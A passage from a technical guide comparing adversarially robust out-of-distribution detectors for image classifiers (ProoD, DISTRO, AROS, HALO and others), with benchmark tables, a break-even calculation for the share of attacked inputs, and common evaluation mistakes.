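The "almost free" in the title doesn't quite apply to training time. The discriminator took about 16 hours on one older graphics card and the classifier took 4 hours 20 minutes, so ProoD took almost five times as long as outlier exposure. Meinke and colleagues trained the discriminator for 1,000 epochs but found that 100 would be enough, which would cut the total from about 20 hours to roughly six.

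### How strong the guarantee is

The guaranteed AUROC is the lowest value that any attack on the OOD images could produce. Meinke and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 pixel steps. They compared the guarantee with the AUROC under a strong set of attacks. They also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with and without ProoD's discriminator. All four models below were trained on CIFAR-10, and each detection cell lists the clean, attacked and guaranteed AUROC.

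| Model | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1 / 0.9 / none | 97.3 / 0.0 / none |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 87.4% | 82.7 / 75.3 / none | 90.0 / 84.0 / none |
| The same classifier with ProoD's discriminator | 87.4% | 82.9 / 75.6 / 14.3 | 90.4 / 84.5 / 17.9 |

The guarantee is tight, since the attacks came within about a point of it. It is also weak, because an AUROC of 46% is below chance, although outlier exposure alone falls to almost zero. The guaranteed AUROC was only 9–23% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and 53–67% on a set of larger photographs of nine types of animal.

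Although the adversarial training used no outliers, the resulting classifier's AUROC under attack was about 30 points higher than ProoD's. Adversarial training also lowered the classifier's accuracy by nearly 8 points and its clean AUROC by 7–8 points. ProoD avoids most of these losses but lacks most of the protection.

The guarantee is weaker still at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepted 95% of ID images, attacks got 99–100% of the OOD images past ProoD, and the guaranteed FPR95 was 100% on nearly every OOD set. This happens because of a correction to the discriminator. Its training treats ID and OOD images as equally common, which makes d too low on normal images and harms clean detection. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add 3 to the discriminator's output before converting it to a probability, which multiplies the odds of "ID" by about 20. This raises the digit's limit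 from 0.45 to 0.94, and its final confidence can reach 0.95. Many genuine photographs have lower confidence than that, so a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine photographs accepts the digit too.

ProoD therefore suits a team that can tolerate many false alarms, or that wants some protection without changing its classifier. For perturbations of 8/255, about three times the size used in training, its guaranteed AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data was still 30–50%. The AUROC of ATOM and ACET, which train on attacked outliers, fell below 10% under attacks of that size.

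ProoD does not protect ID images, so an attacker can still make a normal photograph look unfamiliar or change its predicted label. The discriminator can be added to a robust classifier without retraining either one, as the last row of the table shows, but this raised AUROC under attack by half a point or less.

### Removing the attack before classifying

Another approach is to clean the image before classifying it. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise, so a team can use a ready-made one as a filter. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding random noise to the image, removing the noise with the diffusion model, and classifying the result. The added noise masks the attacker's small, carefully chosen change, and the diffusion model then removes most of both.

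In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) put such a filter in front of ProoD's classifier and kept ProoD's discriminator, which takes the original image as input. They call the combination DISTRO, and no part of it needs adversarial training. The denoiser runs only once per image, because repeated denoising could add details that weren't in the image and in effect determine its class.

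On CIFAR-10, DISTRO matched ProoD's clean accuracy of 95.5% and clean AUROC of 98.7%. Attacks on OOD images at a budget of 0.01 lowered DISTRO's AUROC to 83% and ProoD's to 64%. Some of that advantage came from the particular pre-trained models. When Franco and colleagues retrained every method with a ResNet-18, DISTRO reached 72% and ProoD 65%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the difference was under 3 points.

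The filter also protects the classifier's labels from attack, which ProoD alone doesn't do. Under AutoAttack, DISTRO classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 27% at 8/255, compared with 3% and 0% for ProoD. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches about 57% at 8/255, so the filter is useful mainly against weak attacks.

Every prediction now requires running the diffusion model as well as the classifier and the discriminator. The diffusion model is a full image generator, so it probably takes longer to run than a ResNet-18. This added time grows with the number of predictions, whereas training happens only once.

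Certificates take far more computation. Randomised smoothing, the method behind them, classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the predictions. If the averaged probability p of the top class exceeds one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

`σ · Φ⁻¹(p)`

can alter the label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.9, the protected distance is 0.15. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes more than ten times as large.

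Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. These need only forward runs, so certifying one image takes about as much computation as 3,300 full passes, not counting the diffusion model. The computation for HALO's entire adversarial training run would certify only about 20,000 images with a ResNet-18, so a team that wants a certificate for every input would soon use more computation than it saved on training.

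Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed ℓ2 AUROC of 89% for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, which shouldn't be read like ProoD's guarantee. It rests on an upper bound on the model's confidence near an image,

`p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)`

This limit is 0.80 when p is 0.6, but it exceeds 1 once p passes about 0.66 and is then uninformative. When p is one half or less, they can't certify the image, so they set its score to zero, and an uncertified OOD image therefore counts as detected. ATOM scores 97% on this measure, but attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which allows larger changes than the certificates cover, reduce its AUROC to 45%. DISTRO's guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks comes from ProoD's discriminator and is the same as ProoD's, about 60% on average over the OOD sets.

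### Fake outliers and stable features

AROS, the detector by Mirzaei and Mathis, needs no outlier images and attacks none during training. It works in four steps:

1. It trains a classifier adversarially on ID images and removes the last layer, leaving a network that turns images into features.
2. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws random points from the unlikely outer parts. These points serve as fake OOD features.
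3. It trains a small detector to separate real ID features from fake ones.
4. For a new image, the detector's probability of "OOD" is the OOD score.

The detector's main component is a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves the features z according to dz/dt = h(z) for a fixed time. Features that start at an equilibrium, a point where h(z) = 0, don't move. The equilibrium is stable if features that start near it drift back to it. If an attacker slightly shifts features away from a stable equilibrium, the layer would shrink that shift.

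Stability depends on the matrix of derivatives of h at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets this condition. Its slowest-decaying direction shrinks as e^(−1.38t), so a displacement falls to about a thousandth of its starting size over the 5 time units that AROS uses. The training loss favors such matrices. A last layer with orthogonal weights helps keep the end points of ID and OOD features far apart. One of the stability terms printed in the paper has the opposite sign from the one described in its explanation, so it is worth checking the released code before reimplementing it.

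This argument holds near the equilibrium, and the loss encourages the condition but doesn't prove that it holds for a new image, so AROS offers no certificate like ProoD's. But its measured results are much stronger. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% when both ID and OOD images were attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. No earlier method in the comparison exceeded 38% under that attack. The attack raised AROS's FPR95 only from 39% to 45%.

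Mirzaei and Mathis removed or replaced one component at a time:

| Version of AROS | CIFAR-100 as OOD, clean | CIFAR-100 as OOD, attacked | SVHN as OOD, clean | SVHN as OOD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.2 | 80.1 | 93.0 | 86.4 |
| Ordinary loss instead of the stability loss | 81.4 | 17.6 | 86.9 | 23.5 |
| Standard backbone, no adversarial training | 90.1 | 56.7 | 93.8 | 51.5 |
| Ordinary last layer | 85.6 | 67.3 | 88.2 | 74.6 |
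| Random noise as fake features | 85.3 | 76.5 | 89.4 | 78.1 |

The stability loss matters most. Adversarial training of the backbone raises AUROC under attack by 23–35 points but slightly lowers clean AUROC, as described in the previous section.

Training still takes a long time, because the backbone is a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 200 epochs with PGD-10, which makes about 110 million image passes on CIFAR-10. That would take about 130 hours on an H100, based on the estimates for the same network in the section on clean accuracy. Mirzaei and Mathis report 15 hours on a slower card, plus 15 more for the fake features and the detector. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless the timed run used a smaller network or a shorter schedule, so a team should time a few hundred steps before relying on either figure.

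A smaller backbone needs far less computation. With a ResNet-18, AROS reached 82.2% on clean inputs and 74.4% under attack on the same pair of datasets, both 6 points below the full version. Starting from a ResNet-18 already adversarially trained on ImageNet raised these to 90.2% and 78.0%.

A team that uses AROS's robust backbone to predict labels loses clean accuracy, as with any adversarial training. Running AROS beside a standard classifier would keep that classifier's accuracy, but every input would then pass through both networks.

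### Attacks built for the defence

A high AUROC under attack is reliable only if the attack is strong, and some published scores have not held up under later attacks. ATOM's developers reported an almost perfect AUROC on attacked outliers for ATOM and for the ACET models they trained. Meinke and colleagues attacked the same published models with a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the budget used to train them. ATOM's AUROC fell to 9–40% on CIFAR-10. ACET's stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 2% or less on CIFAR-100.

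The original attacks probably failed because training on outliers makes the score almost flat around those outliers. Where the score is exactly flat, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Meinke and colleagues started their searches from several points, including a low-contrast version of the image and slightly noisy copies. They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

AROS's result with a standard backbone deserves the same suspicion. The same attack almost completely defeated post-hoc detectors on a standard classifier, so it would be surprising if a small layer trained on similarly fragile features reached 57% by itself. PGD may instead have trouble getting a useful gradient through the differential equation.

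Mirzaei and Mathis ran other attacks on the complete AROS. AutoAttack, without the parts that require more than two classes, lowered AUROC to 78.9%, and a version that adapts its search to the model lowered it to 76.4%. Adversarial images made on other models lowered it only to 82–85%, even at 16/255. This is the expected pattern if PGD's gradients are useful, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the same pattern for HALO with Square Attack and with images made to fool ATD. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, and no independent attack on AROS seems to have been published.

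A simple further test would be to ignore the detector and search for a change that gives an OOD image the same backbone features as some ID photograph. The OOD score depends only on those features, so it would have to match too. If this search succeeds where PGD fails, the 57% reflects a weak attack.

Random defences such as DISTRO pose a different difficulty, because the gradient changes with every draw of noise. Attacks usually handle this by averaging the gradient over several draws at each step. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested this against a defence that uses random shifts, on the related task of spotting defects and other anomalies from a few normal examples. An attack that averaged over ten shifts and followed the gradient through every part of the system lowered AUROC by 5–10 points more than ordinary PGD in most tests.

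Stoica and colleagues found the reverse for ROSS, their 2026 detector, which smooths an OOD score with a small amount of noise. An attack that averaged over five noise draws left AUROC about 3 points higher than an attack on the unsmoothed score. A team testing a smoothed detector should therefore run both attacks and keep the lower AUROC. Franco and colleagues say that standard attacks become much less effective against diffusion, but their OOD detection results don't include an attack that averages over the noise. DISTRO's lead over ProoD may be smaller against such an attack.

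### Altering only synthetic outliers

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, use adversarial examples mainly to improve clean detection. They start from a trained classifier and generate about 10,000 strange images with a generator that has only seen ID data. During fine-tuning, one gradient step makes each generated image look more familiar by lowering its energy score:

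`x_new = x − ε · sign(∇ₓE(x))`

The model then trains to be unsure about the altered image, as in ordinary outlier exposure. ID images stay clean.

Each update takes one more pass than in outlier exposure, or about three in total if the two batches are the same size. Fine-tuning takes only 10 epochs. The table gives energy-score results averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
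|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.5% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 84.4% |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 94.5% | 96.6% | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | 94.4% | 96.8% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

Clean detection improved by 3 points over ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and by 9 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by less than a point. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always harm clean detection, and the harm seems to depend largely on which images the attack changes. When Botschen and colleagues also altered the ID images, performance became significantly worse. RATIO, which also attacks ID images but with a small ℓ2 budget, is a partial exception.

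The adversarial step accounts for only part of the improvement. Random noise on the outliers gave nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and almost three quarters of it on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance reached 95.6% on the standard CIFAR-10 model without retraining. The eight OOD sets, which included textures, scenes and pure noise, were also fairly easy to detect, and none was as close to the ID data as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10.

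There is little evidence that the method protects the detector. The step size was 0.5, far above 8/255 on any usual pixel scale, but the only attack at test time was a single gradient step on OOD images. A model with catastrophic overfitting could pass that test and still fail against PGD. Training with PGD instead of one step gave consistently worse detection, though Botschen and colleagues don't report whether it protected the detector better.

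Adding random noise to the outliers requires no search and can provide most of the benefit when a team expects no attacker. A team that expects attacks would have to test the fine-tuned model with PGD on both ID and OOD images before relying on it.

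## Deciding whether the protection is worth its cost

An adversarially trained detector does worse than a plain one on clean inputs but much better on attacked ones, so the choice between them depends largely on how often attacks happen. A team with clean and attacked scores for both detectors can easily calculate the share of attacked inputs at which the two perform equally well. In the most even-handed comparison available, that share is about 5% if the detectors are scored by AUROC, and much higher if they are scored by the number of unfamiliar inputs that get past a fixed threshold.

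### Seven methods under one test

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained seven methods on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18, and tested them on six out-of-distribution (OOD) sets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN house numbers, textures, Places365 scenes and MNIST digits. The test attack was PGD with 40 steps at 8/255, aimed at the score each method uses, so they attacked ATOM's "none of these" class and ATD's discriminator. They also trained ATD's feature extractor without the extra images its developers had used. The table gives the average AUROC over the six sets.

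| Method | Clean | ID→OOD attack | OOD→ID attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |

HALO beats the four methods below it in every column, so on these averages the choice is between HALO and the two methods above it. ATOM matches plain outlier exposure on clean inputs and keeps an AUROC of 65% under attacks on OOD inputs, but its AUROC falls below 10% when the attacker alters in-distribution (ID) inputs.

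HALO's clean AUROC is 5.4 points below that of outlier exposure on average. The gap is half a point on textures, 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the outliers used in training come from a similar source to that test set, though the two share no images. Outlier exposure scored 99.97% there.

The gap looks larger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, outlier exposure misses an average of 14% of clean OOD images across the six sets, and HALO misses 36%. If an attacker disguises the OOD images, outlier exposure misses 100% and HALO misses 55%.

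### What the outliers and the helper term contribute

A team that already trains a robust classifier has accepted the loss of accuracy, so it faces a different choice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with TRADES plus helper examples, which is roughly HALO without its outliers. Both had a robust accuracy of about 47.6%, and their clean accuracies were 84.2% and 83.6%. Adding the outliers raised clean AUROC from 76% to 92% and AUROC under both attacks from 44% to 60%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so HALO's scores differ slightly from those in the table above.

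The outlier terms roughly double the number of training passes but do not measurably reduce accuracy. For a team in this position, they are clearly the best option.

The helper term contributes less. Removing it, with β raised to 6 to keep robust accuracy about the same, lowered HALO's AUROC by 1.8 points on clean data and by 1.6 to 2.3 points under the three attacks. Adding an equivalent helper term for the outliers cut AUROC under both attacks from 60% to 51%.

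A team can also gain a few points of AUROC by choosing the post-hoc score well. On the same HALO model, clean AUROC was 89.9% with softmax confidence, 91.1% with both the energy score and GEN (a generalised form of entropy), and 83.2% with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

More training data helped little. HALO's 23-hour run, which added automatically labelled images and used a slightly different network, reached an average clean AUROC of 93.3%, about 2 points higher than the 75-minute run. Its AUROC under both attacks was 60.8%, a point lower than the shorter run's.

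### Moving the balance with η and β

HALO's loss has a weight η on everything that involves outliers and a weight β on the two stability terms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied one weight at a time, with three runs per setting.

Raising η improved AUROC on clean inputs and under every attack, but slightly lowered clean and robust classification accuracy. A larger η pushes the model harder towards uncertain predictions on outliers, which the detector needs. If the model is used only as a detector, η is the first weight to raise.

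β works more like a dial between peace and war. Low values gave high clean accuracy and high clean AUROC, but a lower AUROC when the attacker altered both kinds of input. Raising β from 3 to 6 helped against the combined attack but hurt against either attack alone, probably because the model started from a lower clean score. A team that expects occasional attacks on one kind of input has little reason to go above 3.

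β can also take one value for ID images (β₁) and another for outliers (β₂), which in principle lets a team favour the attack it fears most. The measured effect is tiny.

| Setting | AUROC, ID→OOD attack | AUROC, OOD→ID attack |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 3 (default) | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2 (best against ID→OOD) | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5 (best against OOD→ID) | 77.6% | 80.7% |

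The second setting beats the default in both directions, although the team chose it for only one. Differences of half a point are not much larger than the variation between training runs, and every extra setting requires several more adversarial training runs, so splitting β is hard to justify. Extreme ratios clearly did damage in both directions.

### The share of attacks at which HALO breaks even

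The calculation rests on the definition of AUROC as a comparison of random pairs. Suppose an attacker alters each input, of either kind, with probability p, and decides separately for each. A random pair of one ID and one OOD input then falls into one of four cases:

- The attacker alters neither input, with probability (1 − p)².
- The attacker alters only the ID input, with probability p(1 − p).
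- The attacker alters only the OOD input, also with probability p(1 − p).
- The attacker alters both, with probability p².

Within each case, the chance that the detector ranks the pair correctly is the AUROC measured under that attack. Multiplying each AUROC by the probability of its case and adding gives

`AUROC = (1 − p)² · clean + p(1 − p) · (ID→OOD + OOD→ID) + p² · both`

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the four measured scores are 90.63, 0.37, 0.18 and 0.01 for outlier exposure and 83.44, 66.86, 67.51 and 48.85 for HALO. The formula then gives:

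| Share of inputs attacked | Outlier exposure | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| 5% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| 20% | 58.1% | 76.9% |

They tie at 5.0%. If the attacker can alter only OOD inputs, the formula shortens to `(1 − q) · clean + q · (OOD→ID)`, where q is the share of OOD inputs attacked. HALO starts 7.19 points behind on clean inputs and leads by 67.33 points on attacked ones, so the tie comes at

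`q = 7.19 / (7.19 + 67.33) = 9.6%`

This second form works for any two detectors. For ATOM and HALO it gives 31%, because ATOM keeps an AUROC of 50% when an attacker disguises CIFAR-100 images. That figure may not hold up, because a stronger search by Meinke and colleagues lowered ATOM's AUROC to 9% on one CIFAR-10 pairing. If ATOM's AUROC under attack were 10% here, the point at which it ties with HALO would drop to 12%.

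### The same question at a fixed threshold

For many uses, AUROC overstates HALO's advantage over outlier exposure. Under attack, outlier exposure ranks nearly every disguised OOD image as more familiar than nearly every genuine in-distribution image, which greatly lowers its AUROC. But a deployed detector only accepts or rejects inputs, and an accepted OOD input does the same harm whether it passes narrowly or easily.

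At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, HALO misses 57 of every 100 clean CIFAR-100 images and 73 of every 100 disguised ones. Outlier exposure misses 37 clean images and 100 disguised ones. HALO thus catches 27 more disguised images per 100 but 20 fewer clean ones. The two methods miss the same number when the attacker disguises about 43% of the OOD inputs, compared with a tie at 9.6% by AUROC. Averaged over all six OOD sets, they tie at about 32%.

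A team with a fixed threshold should do the calculation with its own miss rates at that threshold. It may find that a detector with a high AUROC under attack still lets most disguised inputs through.

Neither version includes the classifier's own mistakes. HALO's clean accuracy is 84.2%, about 9 points below a standard ResNet-18. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD images like those in CIFAR-100, and an attacker disguises all 100. HALO catches 27 that outlier exposure would miss, but it mislabels roughly 870 more ordinary images. HALO is worth using only if one missed OOD input does at least as much harm as 32 wrong labels. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, that threshold drops to about 3.

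Some of those mislabelled images would trigger the detector, so the ratios are a little pessimistic. A team can avoid the loss by running HALO beside a standard classifier, as with AROS, but an attacker can still change the labels it gives ID images.

### What the break-even figures assume

The attacker in these figures knows the model completely, including its gradients, and uses the full budget of 8/255 on every attacked input. Many real attackers know less. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked HALO with images made to fool ATD, HALO's AUROC on CIFAR-100 under both attacks was 69%, compared with 45% when the images were made to fool HALO itself.

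They did not run the same test on plain outlier exposure, so its score against a less informed attacker is unknown. If such an attacker, by disguising OOD images, lowered its score to 60% and HALO's to 78%, and the clean scores stayed the same, the break-even point would rise from 9.6% to about 28%, because HALO's protection is worth less against a weaker attacker.

The formula also assumes a fixed attack rate. In practice, attackers go where attacks work, so a detector that fails completely may attract far more of them than one that resists. The attack rate could therefore be higher for outlier exposure than for HALO, which would favour HALO. An average is also misleading if one disguised input can cause a disaster, because an attacker who needs only one success will keep trying.

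### Where the protection is too weak, or nearly free

A break-even point shows which of two detectors is better, but both may be useless. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, HALO's average AUROC over five OOD sets was 78% on clean inputs, 52% under either attack alone and 30% under both. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every input would score 50%. HALO still beats outlier exposure once the attacker disguises more than about 17% of OOD inputs, but it is barely better than guessing on the disguised ones.

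The results were similar with TinyImageNet as the ID data, even with the budget cut to 2/255. The number of classes doesn't seem to be the main reason, since training on only the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 raised AUROC under both attacks by just 3 to 7 points, depending on the OOD set.

On traffic signs, by contrast, HALO beat outlier exposure even with no attacker, so there was no break-even point. With German road signs as the ID data and textures as the OOD data, HALO scored 99.8% on clean inputs and 94.3% under both attacks, against 98.8% and 0.4% for outlier exposure. Textures are easy to tell from road signs, though, so a team should not expect the same result with unfamiliar signs.

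ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, runs 25 noisy copies of each input through an ordinary model, takes the median OOD score, and adjusts it according to how much the copies disagree. On the same six OOD sets, with the same kind of network and the GEN score, its AUROC was 84.7% on clean inputs. At 8/255, it was 57% under ID→OOD attacks and 54% under OOD→ID attacks. HALO scored much higher on all three, but ROSS needs no retraining. With another base score, ROSS had an AUROC of 81% in both directions at 2/255, so it is worth trying where the attacker's budget is small.

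### Rare inputs without an attacker

Some teams with no particular attacker in mind consider adversarial training because they want a detector that handles difficult inputs in general. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* that small perturbations of outliers are unlikely to occur naturally and so test robustness only in a limited way. They instead use a generative model to produce plausible outliers, and search these for the ones a detector most confidently accepts as familiar.

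Adversarial training does not obviously help with ordinary image damage either. Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested how well nine detectors separated the two. Four detectors without adversarial training averaged between 68% and 75%. Four adversarially trained detectors, ATOM, ALOE, ATD and RODEO, averaged between 71% and 74%. Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector, AROS, averaged 82%, but it also has a stabilising layer that the others lack.

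### Evaluation mistakes that flatter a method

These calculations all depend on scores under attack, which vary widely between papers for the same method. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a budget of 8/255 and both ID and OOD inputs under attack, ATD's AUROC is 69% in Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 49% in Lyons Keenan and colleagues and 37% in Mirzaei and Mathis. The differences come mostly from the test sets and the extra training images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), which tests 16 post-hoc detectors, also criticizes the lack of uniform attack settings. It is safest to compare scores only within one paper and to check them for the following mistakes.

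Easy OOD sets can inflate a method's average. ATD scored 95% on MNIST under both attacks and between 35% and 46% on each of the other five sets. Without MNIST, its average drops from 49% to 40%, while that of TRADES rises from 46% to 49%, so MNIST alone determines which of the two looks better. A single average with no separate row for a near-OOD set such as CIFAR-100 is a warning sign. Scores can also be inflated when a test set resembles the training outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, outlier exposure scored 99.98% on TinyImageNet, which resembles those outliers, and 74% on CIFAR-10.

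A small budget also makes a method look more robust than it would at a larger one. ALOE's original tests, for example, used a budget of 1/255. The version of ROSS that kept 81% at 2/255 fell to 59% at 8/255. Readers should check the budget and its norm before looking at the score.

Weak searches for adversarial inputs are harder to spot. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) warns that non-robust detectors can easily appear robust unless the search restarts from several well-chosen points. For some methods, only attacks transferred from other models showed that the detector was not robust. Adding steps to the search matters less, since HALO's scores had almost stopped falling by step 40.

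The simplest check is whether the attack defeats an undefended detector, because an attack that doesn't gives little information about a defended one. Li and colleagues used ten-step attacks from a general toolbox, and the Mahalanobis distance on a standard CIFAR-10 model kept an AUROC of 74% under PGD. Mirzaei and Mathis's attack on the OOD score reduced the same kind of detector to 4% or less. ATOM scored 73% in Li and colleagues' test and 0.5% in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test.

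Such results often come from attacking the predicted label instead of the OOD score. If an attacker makes the classifier mistake a horse for a deer, the image still looks like a familiar animal, so the detector is unlikely to flag it. ATD's AUROC was 92% under label attacks and 84% under attacks on its score, and OSAD's gap was far larger. *TriScore* (October 2026), which presents a post-hoc detector, still uses averages over ten classifier attacks that aren't designed against the detector as its main adversarial results, and reports the adaptive attacks in an appendix.

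Averaging over attacks is a problem because a real attacker can pick whichever attack works best. Li and colleagues' headline figures average the results of five attacks with the clean result, which raises ATOM's score from 73% under PGD to 79%. The 2020 paper on certified detection uses the worst result for each image, which is a better approach.

Some comparisons leave out clean results or mention them only in passing. On CIFAR-100 images, TRADES had the second-best AUROC of the seven methods under both attacks, at 44%. Its clean AUROC was 72%, almost 19 points below that of outlier exposure. A reader who saw only the AUROC under attack, or only how far it fell from the clean value, would think TRADES was a strong detector.

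### An order for the decisions

1. Decide whether anyone could alter the inputs and would gain by it. If not, use outlier exposure or a post-hoc detector, and test it on realistic hard cases.
2. Decide which inputs the attacker can reach. If it is only OOD inputs, a method that leaves ID images clean may be enough, provided it survives a strong attack.
3. Set the budget from what the attacker could plausibly change, in a stated norm.
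4. Measure the current detector on clean and attacked inputs, with the attack aimed at its OOD score and at least one near-OOD set in the test.
5. Train a small robust version and measure it in the same way. Include outliers, and start with HALO's default weights.
6. Work out the break-even share from miss rates at the threshold the team will use, and compare it with the attack rate it expects for each detector.
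7. Check that the robust detector's miss rate under attack is tolerable in itself. If it is not, spend the effort on limiting who can alter the inputs.
8. If the robust detector wins but its accuracy is too low, take the labels from a standard classifier.
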